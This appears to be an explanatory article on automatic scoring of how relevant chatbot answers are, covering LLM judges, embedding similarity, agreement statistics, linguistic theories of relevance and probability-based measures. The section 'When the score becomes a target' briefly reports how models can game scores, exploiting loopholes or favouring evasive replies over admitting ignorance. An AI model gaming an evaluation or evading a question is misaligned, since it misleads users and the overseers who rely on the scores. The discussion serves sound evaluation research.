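# Automatic scoring of how relevant an answer is to its question, and whether padding or evasion can inflate the score

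## What does a relevance score try to measure?

A relevance score measures how far a reply addresses the question. Evaluators mostly compute such scores for large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which are trained on very large amounts of writing to generate text. They usually also score the same reply for other qualities, such as accuracy or fidelity to source documents. The relevance score is meant to catch replies that read well but don't answer the question. Langfuse says in *Answer relevance evaluation for LLM applications* that the most common failure of question-answering systems and support chatbots is not answering the question, rather than getting a fact wrong. Langfuse makes software for monitoring such systems and gives no figures for this claim, so the claim is best treated as a practitioner's impression.

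An invented case makes the distinctions easier to hold on to. A visitor asks, "Is the museum open on Mondays?" The museum is closed on Mondays, and six replies are possible:

- (A) "No, it is closed on Mondays."
- (B) "No, it is closed on Mondays. The building dates from 1911. Its front is sandstone. The main staircase has forty steps."
- (C) "The staff have Mondays off."
- (D) "Opening hours vary, so visitors should plan ahead."
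- (E) "I don't know."
- (F) "Lyon lies where the Rhône meets the Saône."

All six answers are true (E truthfully reports ignorance), so truth does not distinguish them. A answers the question, and B answers it and then adds more text. C answers it only for a visitor who infers that a museum does not open without its staff. D sounds like a response but commits to nothing, while E openly gives no answer. F is included as a floor, so any measure that scores it well has failed.

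### Truth, faithfulness, completeness, concision

An answer's relevance doesn't depend on whether it is true. "Yes, from ten o'clock" is entirely relevant even though it is false, while F is true but irrelevant. In *Ragas*, the paper behind an open-source evaluation toolkit of the same name, Es, James and colleagues (2023) call an answer relevant if it directly addresses the question in an appropriate way, and they explicitly exclude factuality.

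Faithfulness is a separate property. Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they first fetch documents and then pass them to the model along with the question. A reply is faithful if its claims follow from those documents. Suppose the system fetches an outdated leaflet that gives Monday hours of ten to five. Reply A is then relevant and true but unfaithful. "Yes, ten to five" is relevant and faithful but false. A correct quotation of the leaflet's ticket prices is faithful but irrelevant. *Domain-Grounded Evaluation of LLMs in International Student Knowledge* (2025) gives a more typical example from student advising. When asked what an applicant needs to study in some country, a model lists the two documents that the sources require and adds a plausible third that isn't in them.

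Completeness matters when a question has more than one part. If the visitor also asks what a ticket costs, reply A is relevant but incomplete. Microsoft's documentation for its evaluation tools treats completeness as recall, meaning whether the response misses critical information that the expected response contains. Reply B is relevant and complete but not concise, because three of its four sentences don't help someone decide whether to come on Monday.

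Evaluators disagree about what counts as relevance. Es and colleagues penalize both missing parts and redundant material. The Ragas documentation page *Response Relevancy* accordingly gives "France is in western Europe" as a low-relevance answer to a question that also asks for the capital. Langfuse also fails an answer to half a question, but its grading instructions exclude length and correctness. The grading prompt in *ARES* (2023), a framework for evaluating retrieval systems, includes correctness, as does Microsoft's prompt in *RelevanceEvaluator.cs*, a source file in a programming library. On Microsoft's five-point scale, a wrong answer gets 2, a complete answer with nothing extraneous gets 4, and a complete answer with additional relevant insights gets the top mark.

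Reply B could therefore lose marks under one definition of relevance, keep them under another, and gain one under a third if the grader took the sandstone for an insight. Two tools that report "relevance" can be measuring different things. The narrow sense, how well a reply addresses the question whether or not it is true, has a practical advantage over the blends. A system with poor document retrieval tends to produce faithful summaries of the wrong documents, as Langfuse points out, whereas a strong model with no documents tends to produce relevant answers with no support. These problems need different fixes, and a developer can't tell from a single blended score which one to make.

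### On the subject, or an answer to the question

An answer is topically similar to a question if it is about the same subject. Topical similarity is easy to mistake for relevance because most answers have it, but Replies C and D show how the two differ. Reply D is about opening hours, which is the subject of the visitor's question, but it tells the visitor nothing about Monday. Most people would decide not to go after reading Reply C, even though it mentions neither the museum nor its hours.

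People who evaluate search engines were judging relevance long before chatbots. *Overview of the TREC 2021 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition in which assessors graded the passages that search systems returned for a query. A passage scored 3 if it was dedicated to the query and contained the exact answer. It scored 2 if it held some answer that was unclear or "hidden amongst extraneous information", 1 if it seemed related but did not answer the query, and 0 if it had nothing to do with the query. When the organisers reduced the scale to yes or no, they counted only 2 and 3 as relevant. For whole documents, they counted anything with even minimal relevant information, a threshold that suits a reader who plans to browse much better than one who wants an answer.

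That passage scale sorts most of the museum chatbot's replies, though it wasn't designed for chatbots. A gets 3, D gets 1 and F gets 0. B and C both look like 2s, B because it buries its answer and C because it leaves the answer to be inferred. E, "I don't know", has no natural place on the scale because a search engine never returns such a passage, so evaluators of chatbots have to decide for themselves how to score it.

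Documentation for current tools makes the same distinction. Databricks' *Answer & Context Relevance judge & scorers* uses the question "What is the capital of France?" and gives a sentence about Paris and its Eiffel Tower as an example of irrelevant material. The sentence mentions Paris but does not say that it is the capital.

### How software grades a reply

People can grade every reply in a small study, but this becomes impractical as the number of replies grows. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025), three experts graded each of 1,994 replies, for a total of 5,982 gradings, after training sessions and a pilot phase. RAND, the American research institute, names the high cost and slow speed of expert grading as the constraint on evaluating language models at scale. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives consistency as another reason to automate,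 since the same procedure can run on many models. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which joins nine countries and the European Union. Automatic scoring can also monitor live systems, where replies arrive all day. Langfuse suggests scoring 5 to 10 percent of the traffic, enough to notice a drop in relevance after someone changes the model's instructions.

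One family of methods turns texts into numbers and compares the numbers. An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands long, that represents a text. A separate model produces it, and its developers train that model so that texts with similar meanings get lists that lie close together. Cosine similarity then measures how closely two embeddings, *A* and *B*, point in the same direction:

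$$\cos(\theta) = \frac{A \cdot B}{\|A\|\,\|B\|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the bottom multiplies their lengths as vectors. With embeddings of two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24 divided by 5 × 5, or 0.96. Because only direction counts, (3, 4) and (6, 8) give exactly 1. (3, 4) and (4, −3) give 0. The formula allows values down to −1, but text embeddings in practice give values from about 0 to 1, according to *Focusing on Students, not Machines* (2025), a paper on automatic grading of students' answers.

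The formula can't distinguish a text that answers a question from one that only shares its subject, so that distinction has to come from the embedding model or a better choice of which texts to compare. *Answer Interaction in Non-factoid Question Answering Systems* (2019) measured the similarity between questions and their answers and compared it with crowd workers' ratings of answer quality. Very high similarity was rare outside the best of the three quality levels, and near-zero similarity was most common in the worst. Similarity was little help in the middle range, where one pair with a similarity of only 0.56 got the top rating from all three raters. The study used simple word-based representations. Newer embeddings capture more of a sentence's meaning, but comparing them still measures only similarity.

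The other family of methods uses an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to grade or compare replies, typically with a written rubric. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) lists correctness, relevance, coherence and instruction following as possible criteria. A judge can mark one reply on a scale, return a yes or no, or choose the better of two. Because it processes the question and the reply together, it can in principle tell C from D. However, its verdict depends on the wording of the rubric and on any biases the model has.

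Either approach can work with or without a reference answer. A reference-based metric compares the reply with an answer known to be good, such as "No, the museum closes on Mondays". A reference-free metric uses only the question, the reply and sometimes the fetched documents. Reference-free metrics suit relevance because a grader can see that A addresses the question without knowing the museum's hours, and because live traffic comes without reference answers. But graders agree more often when they have a reference. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), which concerns the overall quality of replies and not just relevance, pairs of LLM judges agreed 81.4% of the time on average with a reference and 76.6% without one.

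### Checking the scores against people

An automatic score is only as good as its match with human judgement, and even state-of-the-art LLM judges deviate systematically from people, according to *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026). Researchers report this match using several statistics, which are not interchangeable.

Rank correlation measures how closely a metric's ordering of replies matches people's. It runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. Suppose readers rank the museum replies A, B, C, D, E, F, and a metric produces the same order except that it places D, an evasion, above C, an answer. Spearman's rank correlation, the most common version, is still a high 0.94 despite this error.

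Pairwise agreement is a simpler measure, the share of reply pairs in which the metric gives the higher score to the reply people prefer. The same metric gets 14 of the 15 possible pairs right, or 93%, but the pair it gets wrong is the one that matters most here. Both averages depend heavily on which replies the researchers put into the test, and a set full of replies like F makes any metric look good.

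When two graders give verdicts such as "relevant" and "not relevant", chance inflates the share of cases in which they agree. If people find 95 of 100 replies relevant, a grader that approves every reply without reading it agrees with them 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so the grader that approves everything gets 0.

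Suppose one person accepts museum replies A, B and C as relevant and another accepts only A and B. They agree on five of the six replies, or 83%. Given how often each says yes, they would agree half the time by chance. Kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that they reached, which is (0.83 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or about 0.67. Han and colleagues use a conventional scale that labels 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" agreement.

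Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two graders. Kappa can be much lower than raw agreement. In *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023), annotators judged whether source passages supported a model's replies. They agreed in 86.33% of cases, with a Fleiss' kappa of 70.57%.

A judge's scores can correlate strongly with human scores and still have a low kappa. Han and colleagues describe a hypothetical judge that scores replies 0.3 points lower than people do on a scale from 0 to 1. Its correlation with human scores is 0.95, but its kappa is only 0.45. They mean Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores themselves rather than their ranks, but rank correlation misses the same fault because subtracting a constant from every score doesn't change the order. When they tested 54 models on scoring the accuracy of answers, 36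 reached a correlation of 0.80 with human scores, and 27 of those also passed a stricter test based on kappa.

A metric cannot reasonably be expected to match human judgement more closely than people match each other. When Es and colleagues had two people annotate the same material, they agreed in about 95% of cases on faithfulness and about 90% on answer relevance.

### When the score becomes a target

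A score that only describes a system can be useful even if it is somewhat wrong. Errors matter more when developers use the score to choose between two versions of a model, or to train one, because the process then favours whatever the metric overrates. Random errors mostly average out over many replies, but errors that lean in one direction do not. If a metric tends to score padded replies slightly above shorter ones, a team that keeps whichever version scores higher will drift towards padded replies without intending to.

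A model can inflate its score without intending to. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automating grading favours what a machine can score easily over what the evaluator wanted to know, and that models may exploit loopholes to score highly without solving the task, for instance by finding a test's answers online. It advises checking automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample. However, a sample drawn before training began may contain few of the replies that training later produces.

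Replies D and E show how this could do harm. Langfuse advises marking "I don't know" as not relevant, even when it is the right thing to say, and counting refusals separately. If a developer trains a model on the relevance score alone, and the grader gives D any credit, the model is rewarded more for telling visitors to plan ahead than for admitting that it doesn't know the museum's hours.

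## When does a reply count as relevant in linguistics?

Most linguistic work on relevance goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice. In "Logic and Conversation" (1975), he proposed that people in conversation normally cooperate, and that listeners rely on this to work out what a speaker means. He broke cooperation down into maxims under four headings. Under quality, speakers should say only what they believe and have evidence for. Under manner, they should be clear, brief and orderly. Under quantity, they should say as much as the conversation requires and no more. The only maxim under relation is "be relevant".

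Grice illustrated the maxim of quantity with a car repair, where a mechanic who needs four screws expects to be handed four, not two or six. His example for relation was someone mixing a cake, who doesn't expect to be handed a good book, or even an oven cloth, which will only be useful later. Padding violates both maxims. The date, sandstone and staircase in Reply B are more than the visitor needs, and they have nothing to do with Mondays.

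Evasion violates the first half of the maxim of quantity. Reply D, "Opening hours vary, so visitors should plan ahead", gives less information than the question calls for. It is harder to fault under the maxim of relation because it stays on the subject. Suppose a man asks a friend where Gérard lives, knowing that the friend knows, and the friend says, "Somewhere in the South of France." The man will conclude that his friend doesn't want to tell him. D should be read the same way if the chatbot has the museum's timetable. If it doesn't, two maxims conflict. *Paul Grice*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that a speaker may have to choose between saying less than the listener wants and saying something without enough evidence. In reply E, "I don't know", the chatbot makes that choice openly. A grader that sees only the question and the reply can't tell whether D is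 an evasion or a clumsy version of E.

The maxims also explain how Reply C, "The staff have Mondays off", can work as an answer. In one of Grice's examples, a driver is low on petrol and a passer-by mentions a station around the corner. The remark would be pointless if the station were closed, so the driver infers that it is open. Grice called such an inference an implicature. The visitor who hears Reply C likewise infers that the museum is closed on Mondays, because the staff's day off would otherwise be irrelevant.

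None of this defines relevance. Grice wrote that his short maxim concealed problems he found exceedingly difficult, such as how relevance shifts during a conversation.

### Effects and effort

In *Relevance* (1986), Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson replaced all the maxims with a single trade-off. On their account, a remark is more relevant to a person the more worthwhile cognitive effects it has on them and the less effort it takes to process. Cognitive effects are changes in what the person believes, such as forming a new belief, becoming more or less confident in an old one, or giving one up. A remark usually has more of these effects when the person can combine it with something they already believe. "It is closed on the second day of any week that starts on a Sunday" has about the same effects as Reply A but takes more effort to process, so it is less relevant.

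This gives a reason to dislike padding that doesn't depend on manners. B tells the visitor the same thing about Monday as A but is three sentences longer, and those sentences add almost nothing for a visitor with no interest in architecture. D is quick to read but changes very little.

As a basis for scoring, the theory has two weaknesses. Critics object that relevance in this sense can't be measured, so nobody can say when a remark is "relevant enough". The theory also ties relevance to the listener rather than to the question. "You've dropped your wallet" is highly relevant to the visitor but doesn't answer the question about Mondays. A visitor who loves sandstone might even get more out of B than out of A. In *Information structure in discourse* (Roberts, 2012), first circulated in 1996, the linguist Craige Roberts notes that Sperber and Wilson don't relate relevance to the speakers' immediate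 goals, but her own definition depends on the question the speakers are trying to answer.

### Relevance to a question

That approach needs a definition of a question. The standard one comes from Groenendijk and Stokhof (1984), *Studies on the Semantics of Questions and the Pragmatics of Answers*. It starts from the set of all possible situations, where each situation is a complete way things could be. A question partitions this set, which means it divides the set into cells so that every situation falls into exactly one. All the situations in a cell share the same complete answer.

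The question "Is the museum open on Mondays?" has two cells, one for open and one for closed. The situations in the closed cell can differ in any other respect, such as what the building is made of, but the museum is closed on Mondays in all of them. "On which days of the week is the museum open?" has 2⁷, or 128, cells because the museum can be open or closed on each of the seven days.

A statement is also a set of situations, namely those in which it is true. A statement *p* is a partial answer to a question *Q* if it rules out at least one cell *q*, meaning that *p* and *q* have no situation in common:

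$$p \cap q = \varnothing \quad \text{for some } q \in Q$$

A reply is a complete answer if all the situations in which it is true lie in the same cell. "It is closed on Mondays" is a complete answer to the visitor's question but only a partial answer to the question about the whole week, where it rules out 64 of the 128 cells.

Groenendijk and Stokhof suggested that the topic of a conversation is a question, spoken or implied, and that this question determines which assertions are relevant. Roberts built a theory on that idea, treating conversation as a game in which the players pool information to find out how things are. When they accept a question, it goes on top of a stack and stays on the stack until they answer it or find that they can't. The question on top is the question under discussion. In her theory, an assertion is relevant if and only if it at least partly answers that question.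 A further question is relevant if it belongs to a strategy for answering the question under discussion.

A speaker can give the partial answer without stating it. Roberts also counts answers that follow from a remark together with what everyone already takes for granted, and answers that a remark implicates. Applied to the museum, the rule gives these results:

| Reply | Answers still possible | Relevant? |
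|---|---|---|
| A (closed) | closed | yes |
| B (closed, plus three facts) | closed | yes, as a single statement |
| C (staff off) | closed, if no museum opens without staff; otherwise both | depends on shared assumptions |
| D (hours vary) | open, closed | no |
| E (I don't know) | open, closed | no |
| F (Lyon's rivers) | open, closed | no |

The rule separates C from D, whereas comparing their subject matter would rank them in the wrong order. The rule also does not depend on whether a reply is true, since a false "Yes, from ten o'clock" rules out a cell just as A does.

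However, it puts D, E and F in the same class. Agha and Warstadt (2020), in *Non-resolving responses to polar questions*, accept this for "I don't know", reasoning that the reply makes no progress on the question. They cite the linguist Jonathan Ginzburg's test of whether one could truthfully report that the speaker provided information about the matter. A person who says "I haven't got a clue" when asked about a train has not provided information about when it leaves. But they concede that such replies are arguably cooperative, and that calling them relevant may be closer to what Grice meant. A thesis, *Discourse-level information structure and the challenge of metadiscursives*, argues that Roberts's account makes false predictions about remarks on the conversation itself. Grouping D, E and F together is awkward for a chatbot, because a developer would want an honest admission of ignorance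 to score differently from a fact about Lyon.

### Relevant replies that rule nothing out

A yes-or-no question has only two possible answers, so ruling one out establishes the other, and every partial answer is also a complete answer. Under Roberts's rule, an assertion is therefore relevant to a yes-or-no question only if it resolves the question, but ordinary conversation contains many counterexamples.

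In an example from Agha and Warstadt, one person asks, "Will we cancel the picnic?" and another replies, "If it rains." The reply is plainly relevant, but both cancelling and going ahead remain possible. There are four possible situations: rain and cancelled, rain and not cancelled, dry and cancelled, dry and not cancelled. "We'll cancel if it rains" rules out only the second, so the reply shrinks the "not cancelled" cell and leaves the "cancelled" cell intact.

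They call such a statement a reductive answer, meaning that either the statement or its negation is a partial answer. The picnic reply qualifies because its negation, "It will rain and we won't cancel", would settle the question. The rationale is that finding out whether a statement is true makes sense if one of the two outcomes would resolve the question. "She might have" is a reductive answer to "Did Lucy win the race?", because if there is no possibility that she won, she didn't. A remark about Mary's travel plans is still irrelevant to whether John is going to a festival, since neither the remark nor its negation settles anything about John.

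The wider definition counts more evasive replies as relevant. Suppose the chatbot rewords D as "It is open on Mondays if the schedule allows." This rules out only situations in which the schedule allows Monday opening but the museum stays closed anyway. Those situations all lie in the closed cell, so the reply is a reductive answer, although the visitor has learned almost nothing. Agha and Warstadt recognise that very uninformative replies qualify, and they regard this as correct. One of their examples is a parent telling a child that it can have a pony "if I win the lottery". Their view is plausible as a claim about what fits into a conversation, but a developer who gave every reductive answer full marks would reward very uninformative replies.

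The definition is still too narrow. "It's cloudy" is a relevant reply to "Is it going to rain?", but it rules out neither answer, because it can be cloudy with or without rain. Its negation doesn't rule one out either, because a clear sky can cloud over by evening. *Testing Bayesian measures of relevance in discourse* (Warstadt and Agha, 2022) ranks "It's cloudy" as more relevant than "It rained last week" and less relevant than "The forecast predicted rain". Neither Roberts's rule nor reductive answers can reproduce that order, since all three replies fail both tests.

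Hartzell (2025), in *Representing Relevance*, describes two doctors who want to know whether a patient has a genetic trait that half the population carries. A blood test raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9. That might be enough to prescribe a drug with few side effects, but under Roberts's rule the result is irrelevant because it excludes neither possibility. The rule also makes Reply C irrelevant for a visitor who thinks volunteers might open the museum without the staff, because the reply makes closure more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Only a graded measure based on probabilities can count that as relevant.

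### Why padding survives

The same rule that is too strict about clouds is too lax about padding. Take any partial answer *p*, which rules out some cell *q*, and join it to any other statement *r*. The combined statement is true only in situations where *p* is already true, so it can't overlap with *q* either:

$$(p \cap r) \cap q \subseteq p \cap q = \varnothing$$

The combination of *p* and *r* is therefore also a partial answer. It isn't a contradiction if *r* is compatible with *p*, and it is true if both are true. This holds even if *r* has no connection with the question. In Agha and Warstadt's example, a person asks whether Jane went to a festival and hears, "Yes, and there's life on Mars." The reply about the museum likewise stays relevant if one adds the sandstone, the staircase and the complete history of Lyon.

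Applying the rule to each sentence separately passes the first sentence of B and fails the other three, but it makes the result depend on punctuation. "No, this sandstone building from 1911, with its staircase of forty steps, is closed on Mondays" contains the same padding in one sentence, and the whole sentence passes.

Padding has a different and rather odd effect on reductive answers. "We'll cancel if it rains, and there's life on Mars" is no longer a reductive answer, because the claim about Mars rules out situations in both cells. Padding therefore disqualifies a hedged reply but not a definite one. The wider definition also admits filler joined by "or". "She went to the festival, or there is life on Mars" counts as relevant because its negation implies that she didn't go.

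Agha and Warstadt observe that needless detail is uncooperative without sounding out of place, so a defender of Roberts could treat verbosity as a matter of quantity and leave it out of the definition of relevance. But the remark about Mars does sound out of place, so Agha and Warstadt add a second condition, Stack Relevance. An assertion must match a whole cell, or several together, of some question on the stack. A matches the closed cell exactly. B picks out only the part of that cell in which the building is sandstone, dates from 1911 and has the staircase, so it fails unless someone has also asked about the building.

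The condition excludes padding, but it also excludes C. A museum can be closed on a day when its staff are at work, so the staff's day off covers only part of the closed cell. Whether a reply meets the condition also depends on which questions are on the stack. Roberts allows for a "Big Question", which asks how things are and gives every situation its own cell. Agha and Warstadt have to keep it off the stack, because every statement matches some set of its cells, so no statement would ever fail the condition.

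### Ranking answers by what they add

Another remedy keeps padded answers relevant but ranks them lower. A set of lecture slides, *The pragmatics of questions and answers, Part 2*, illustrates the problem with a man who asks whether Sam is happy at his new job and hears, "Yes, and he hasn't been to jail yet." It then gives a preference ordering that it credits to Groenendijk and Stokhof and to the philosopher Robert van Rooij. Write Ans(*p*, *Q*) for the set of cells that a statement *p* leaves possible. Then *p* ranks above *r* if

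$$\mathrm{Ans}(p,Q) \subsetneq \mathrm{Ans}(r,Q), \quad \text{or} \quad \mathrm{Ans}(p,Q) = \mathrm{Ans}(r,Q) \ \text{and} \ r \subsetneq p$$

The first condition favours the statement that rules out more answers. The second applies only when both leave the same answers possible, and it favours the statement that claims less. (A statement that claims less is true in more situations, so it is the larger set.)

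A and B both leave "closed" as the only possible answer. B implies A and adds three more claims, so A ranks above B. B still ranks above D, E and F, which leave both answers possible. This is roughly the order most people would want, and it doesn't depend on judging whether the detail about sandstone is interesting.

The ordering doesn't measure how much worse B is than A, and it often can't rank two replies against each other. B and C both leave only "closed" as a possible answer for a visitor who assumes that museums need staff, but neither implies the other, so they have no order. D, E and F have no order among themselves for the same reason. "The museum is either open on Mondays or it isn't" ranks above all three, because it leaves the same two answers possible and contains no information. Padding also matters only as a tiebreaker. If someone asks for the whole week's opening days, a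 reply that covers all seven days and then adds the history of Lyon ranks above a brief one that covers six.

Helpful additions are a harder problem. "No, but it is open on Tuesdays" ranks below a plain "No", just as B does, although a visitor planning a trip would probably be glad of the extra information. The longer reply would score higher on Microsoft's scale, which gives its top mark for additional relevant insights. Van Rooij's work suggests a way to tell the two additions apart. He treats questions as a means of solving a decision problem, and stresses in *Questioning to Resolve Decision Problems* (2003) that whether an answer is appropriate depends on the context. "Muhammad Ali" is often a good answer to "Who is Cassius Clay?", but it is no use to someone who has heard neither name.

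The visitor presumably has to decide when to come, so the underlying question is which days the museum is open. Relative to that question, A leaves 64 of the 128 cells and "No, but it is open on Tuesdays" leaves 32, so the longer reply now ranks higher. B still leaves 64 and still ranks below A. The useful addition now raises a reply's rank and the padding lowers it, but only because someone has guessed correctly what the visitor wants to know. If a grader guessed "What is the museum like?" instead, the sandstone would count as relevant.

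## Can relevance be measured as a change in belief?

Grading relevance by degrees requires knowing how likely the listener finds each possible answer before and after the reply. Suppose the visitor thinks the museum is as likely to be open on Mondays as closed, so the prior probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5. Reply C, "The staff have Mondays off", might raise the probability of "closed" only to 0.9, because volunteers could still open the doors. The posterior probabilities are then 0.9 for "closed" and 0.1 for "open". A measure that compares the prior with the posterior can give C some credit even though C rules nothing out.

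### Less uncertainty or a different belief

The usual measures come from information theory, which counts information in bits. Learning something that had probability *p* conveys log₂(1/*p*) bits, so the result of a fair coin toss conveys 1 bit, and news that had a one-in-four chance conveys 2. The entropy of a question is the number of bits its answer will convey on average:

$$H(Q) = \sum_{q \in Q} P(q)\,\log_2 \frac{1}{P(q)}$$

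The sum runs over the possible answers *q*. A yes-or-no question has an entropy of 1 bit when both answers are equally likely, 0.47 bits when one has a probability of 0.9, and 0 when the listener is certain.

Robert van Rooij, who then spelled his name van Rooy, proposed the drop in entropy as a measure of relevance in *Relevance of Communicative acts*. He meant it for conversations in which people only want to find out what is true and have no action to choose. For a reply *a*, the entropy reduction is

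$$\mathrm{ER}(a) = H(Q) - H(Q \mid a)$$

where *H*(*Q* | *a*) is the entropy of the posterior.

Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, instead measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. It takes the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's new and old probability, then averages these logarithms using the new probabilities as weights:

$$\mathrm{KL}(a) = \sum_{q \in Q} P(q \mid a)\,\log_2 \frac{P(q \mid a)}{P(q)}$$

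For Reply C, the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47, a reduction of 0.53. The KL divergence is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or 0.76 − 0.23, which is also 0.53. The two measures are always equal when the prior gives all *n* answers the same probability, because the KL divergence is then log₂ *n*, the prior's entropy, minus the posterior's entropy.

Entropy reduction and KL divergence can differ when the listener already leans towards one answer. Warstadt and Agha imagine a race in which a horse called Admiral has an 80% chance of winning until a rival takes a fifty-metre lead, which cuts the chance to 20%. The entropy is 0.72 bits before and after, so the entropy reduction is 0. The KL divergence is 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.8) + 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.2) = −0.4 + 1.6 = 1.2 bits.

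That announcement is relevant to anyone who bet on Admiral, but entropy reduction doesn't capture this because it depends only on how sure listeners are, not on which outcome they expect. It can also be negative. If Admiral is 99% certain to win and the rival then draws level, so that each has a 50% chance, the entropy reduction is −0.92 bits. A chatbot scored this way would lose marks for warning an overconfident visitor that the museum has just changed its timetable.

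KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the probabilities don't change. However, it undervalues answers that the listener expected. If the visitor is already 80% sure that the museum is closed, Reply A makes the visitor certain but scores only 0.32 bits, about a quarter of what a vague hint would score by moving the visitor from 80% to 20%. Entropy reduction handles this case better. It gives Reply A 0.72 bits, which is all of the visitor's initial uncertainty.

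The choice between entropy reduction and KL divergence matters for grading replies but not for choosing questions. *Utility, informativity and protocols* (van Rooij, 2004) shows that the two measures have the same average over all the replies a question might receive. Suppose a visitor who is 80% sure of "closed" asks a guard. There is a 20% chance of a reply that lowers this to 20%, and an 80% chance of one that raises it to 95%. Entropy reduction scores the second reply higher, at 0.44 bits against 0 for the first, while KL divergence scores the first higher, at 1.2 bits against 0.14. Weighted by the chance of each reply, both measures average 0.35 bits, so they give the same value for asking the guard.

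### Hartzell's axioms

Hartzell tries to settle the choice by listing what a measure of relevance should do and proving that only one formula does it. His formula uses only the prior and the posterior, which are the listener's probabilities before and after hearing a statement, regardless of how the listener got from one to the other. An older measure, from the statistician I. J. Good, divides the probability of the evidence given a hypothesis by the overall probability of the evidence. It calculates how far a statement should move someone who follows Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities. Hartzell wants to measure relevance for the people actually talking, who may use some other rule or reason badly. If a visitor wrongly believes that sandstone museums open on Mondays, then the fact that a museum is sandstone is relevant, for that visitor, to whether it opens on Monday.

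He first defines *d*(*x*, *y*), the information gained when the probability of a single answer goes from *x* to *y*, and then combines these gains over all the answers. His six axioms are:

1. The gain is zero if and only if the probability stays the same.
2. Multiplying both probabilities by the same positive number leaves the gain unchanged. Going from 0.05 to 0.1 counts the same as going from 0.4 to 0.8, and both count for more than going from 0.2 to 0.3.
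3. The total gain doesn't depend on the route. If one blood test moves a probability from 0.5 to 0.3 and another moves it on to 0.8, the total is the same as if the tests had come in the other order and moved it from 0.5 to 0.9 to 0.8.
4. The gain changes smoothly, without jumps or sharp corners.
5. The gain for a whole distribution is the average of the gains for its answers, weighted by their posterior probabilities.
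6. Relevance is the gain from prior to posterior plus the gain from posterior to prior, so a change counts the same in either direction.

The proof is short. If the route makes no difference, the gain must be a difference between two values of some function, *F*(*y*) − *F*(*x*). By the second axiom, this difference depends only on the ratio of *y* to *x*, and the smooth functions with that property are logarithms. Up to a choice of unit, *d*(*x*, *y*) is therefore log(*y*/*x*). The fifth axiom turns this into KL divergence, and the sixth adds the KL divergence in the opposite direction. The result is the symmetrised KL divergence, where *X* and *Y* are the prior and posterior distributions:

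$$R(X,Y) = \sum_i (y_i - x_i)\,\log_2 \frac{y_i}{x_i}$$

The fifth axiom keeps tiny probabilities from dominating the score. In Hartzell's example, a man tests positive for a rare disease, and the probability that he has it rises from 0.0001 to 0.001. This tenfold increase is a gain of 3.3 bits for that one answer, but he is still almost certainly healthy, and the full measure is about 0.003 bits.

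For the two doctors whose blood test raised the probability of a genetic trait from 0.5 to 0.9, the formula gives 0.4 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + (−0.4) × log₂(0.1/0.5). That is 0.34 + 0.93, or about 1.27 bits. The table sets this beside the other measures, in bits:

| Change in the probability of one of two answers | Entropy reduction | KL divergence | Symmetrised KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1.27 |
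| 0.9 to 0.5 | −0.53 | 0.74 | 1.27 |
| 0.8 to 0.2 | 0 | 1.20 | 2.40 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.72 | 0.32 | infinite |

The proof is only as persuasive as its axioms. The first four lead to the logarithm without mentioning it, but the last two nearly state the formula. Without the sixth, the result is ordinary KL divergence. There is some reason to reject the sixth when grading replies, because it gives the same score to a change in a visitor's belief from 0.5 to 0.9, which leaves them with a good idea of whether to come, and a change from 0.9 to 0.5, which takes that idea away. The second axiom is also slightly awkward for Hartzell, because he defends it with Bayes' theorem after allowing listeners to ignore that theorem.

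Other requirements lead to other formulas. Knuth's *Measuring Questions* starts from the logical relations between questions and arrives at Shannon entropy, which entropy reduction uses. However, it measures how far one question answers another and does not grade replies. Hartzell accepts that people who expect different things of relevance may choose different axioms, but he thinks it is up to them to say which of his are wrong.

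### Thresholds and ruled-out answers

Almost any remark shifts some probability a little, say from 0.5 to 0.5001, so Hartzell calls a remark relevant only if *R* exceeds a threshold *k*. The threshold falls as the stakes rise. News that changes the chance of rain by 0.01 is irrelevant to people deciding whether to postpone a birthday party, but relevant to people about to climb Everest. If the chance goes from 0.5 to 0.51, *R* is about 0.0006 bits, so *k* would have to be below that for the climbers and above it for the party. Hartzell suggests measuring the stakes by how much better or worse the possible outcomes are, but he leaves this for later work and gives no method for setting *k*.

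The infinite value in the table is a more serious problem for scoring. When a reply rules out an answer, that answer's posterior probability is 0, and the formula takes the logarithm of 0, which makes the result infinite. Hartzell's final definition handles these replies separately. It counts an assertion as relevant if it rules out at least one answer, as in Roberts's theory, or if it shifts the probabilities enough for *R* to exceed the threshold. He says *R* is not suited to comparing the two kinds of reply.

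His definition therefore classifies Reply A correctly but gives no usable number. If the visitor believes the chatbot completely, A passes under the clause for ruled-out answers. B also passes, because a partial answer with added facts is still a partial answer. C gets 1.27 bits, but the definition doesn't measure how much better A is than C.

One way round this is to assume that nobody trusts a chatbot completely, but the score then depends heavily on how much doubt remains. If A raises the visitor's belief from 0.5 to 0.99, *R* is 3.2 bits, and if it raises it to 0.999, *R* is 5.0. Ordinary KL divergence gives 0.92 and 0.99 bits for the same two changes, and exactly 1 bit for complete certainty. KL divergence is more practical for grading direct answers, though it lacks the symmetry Hartzell wants.

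### When a reply changes what someone does

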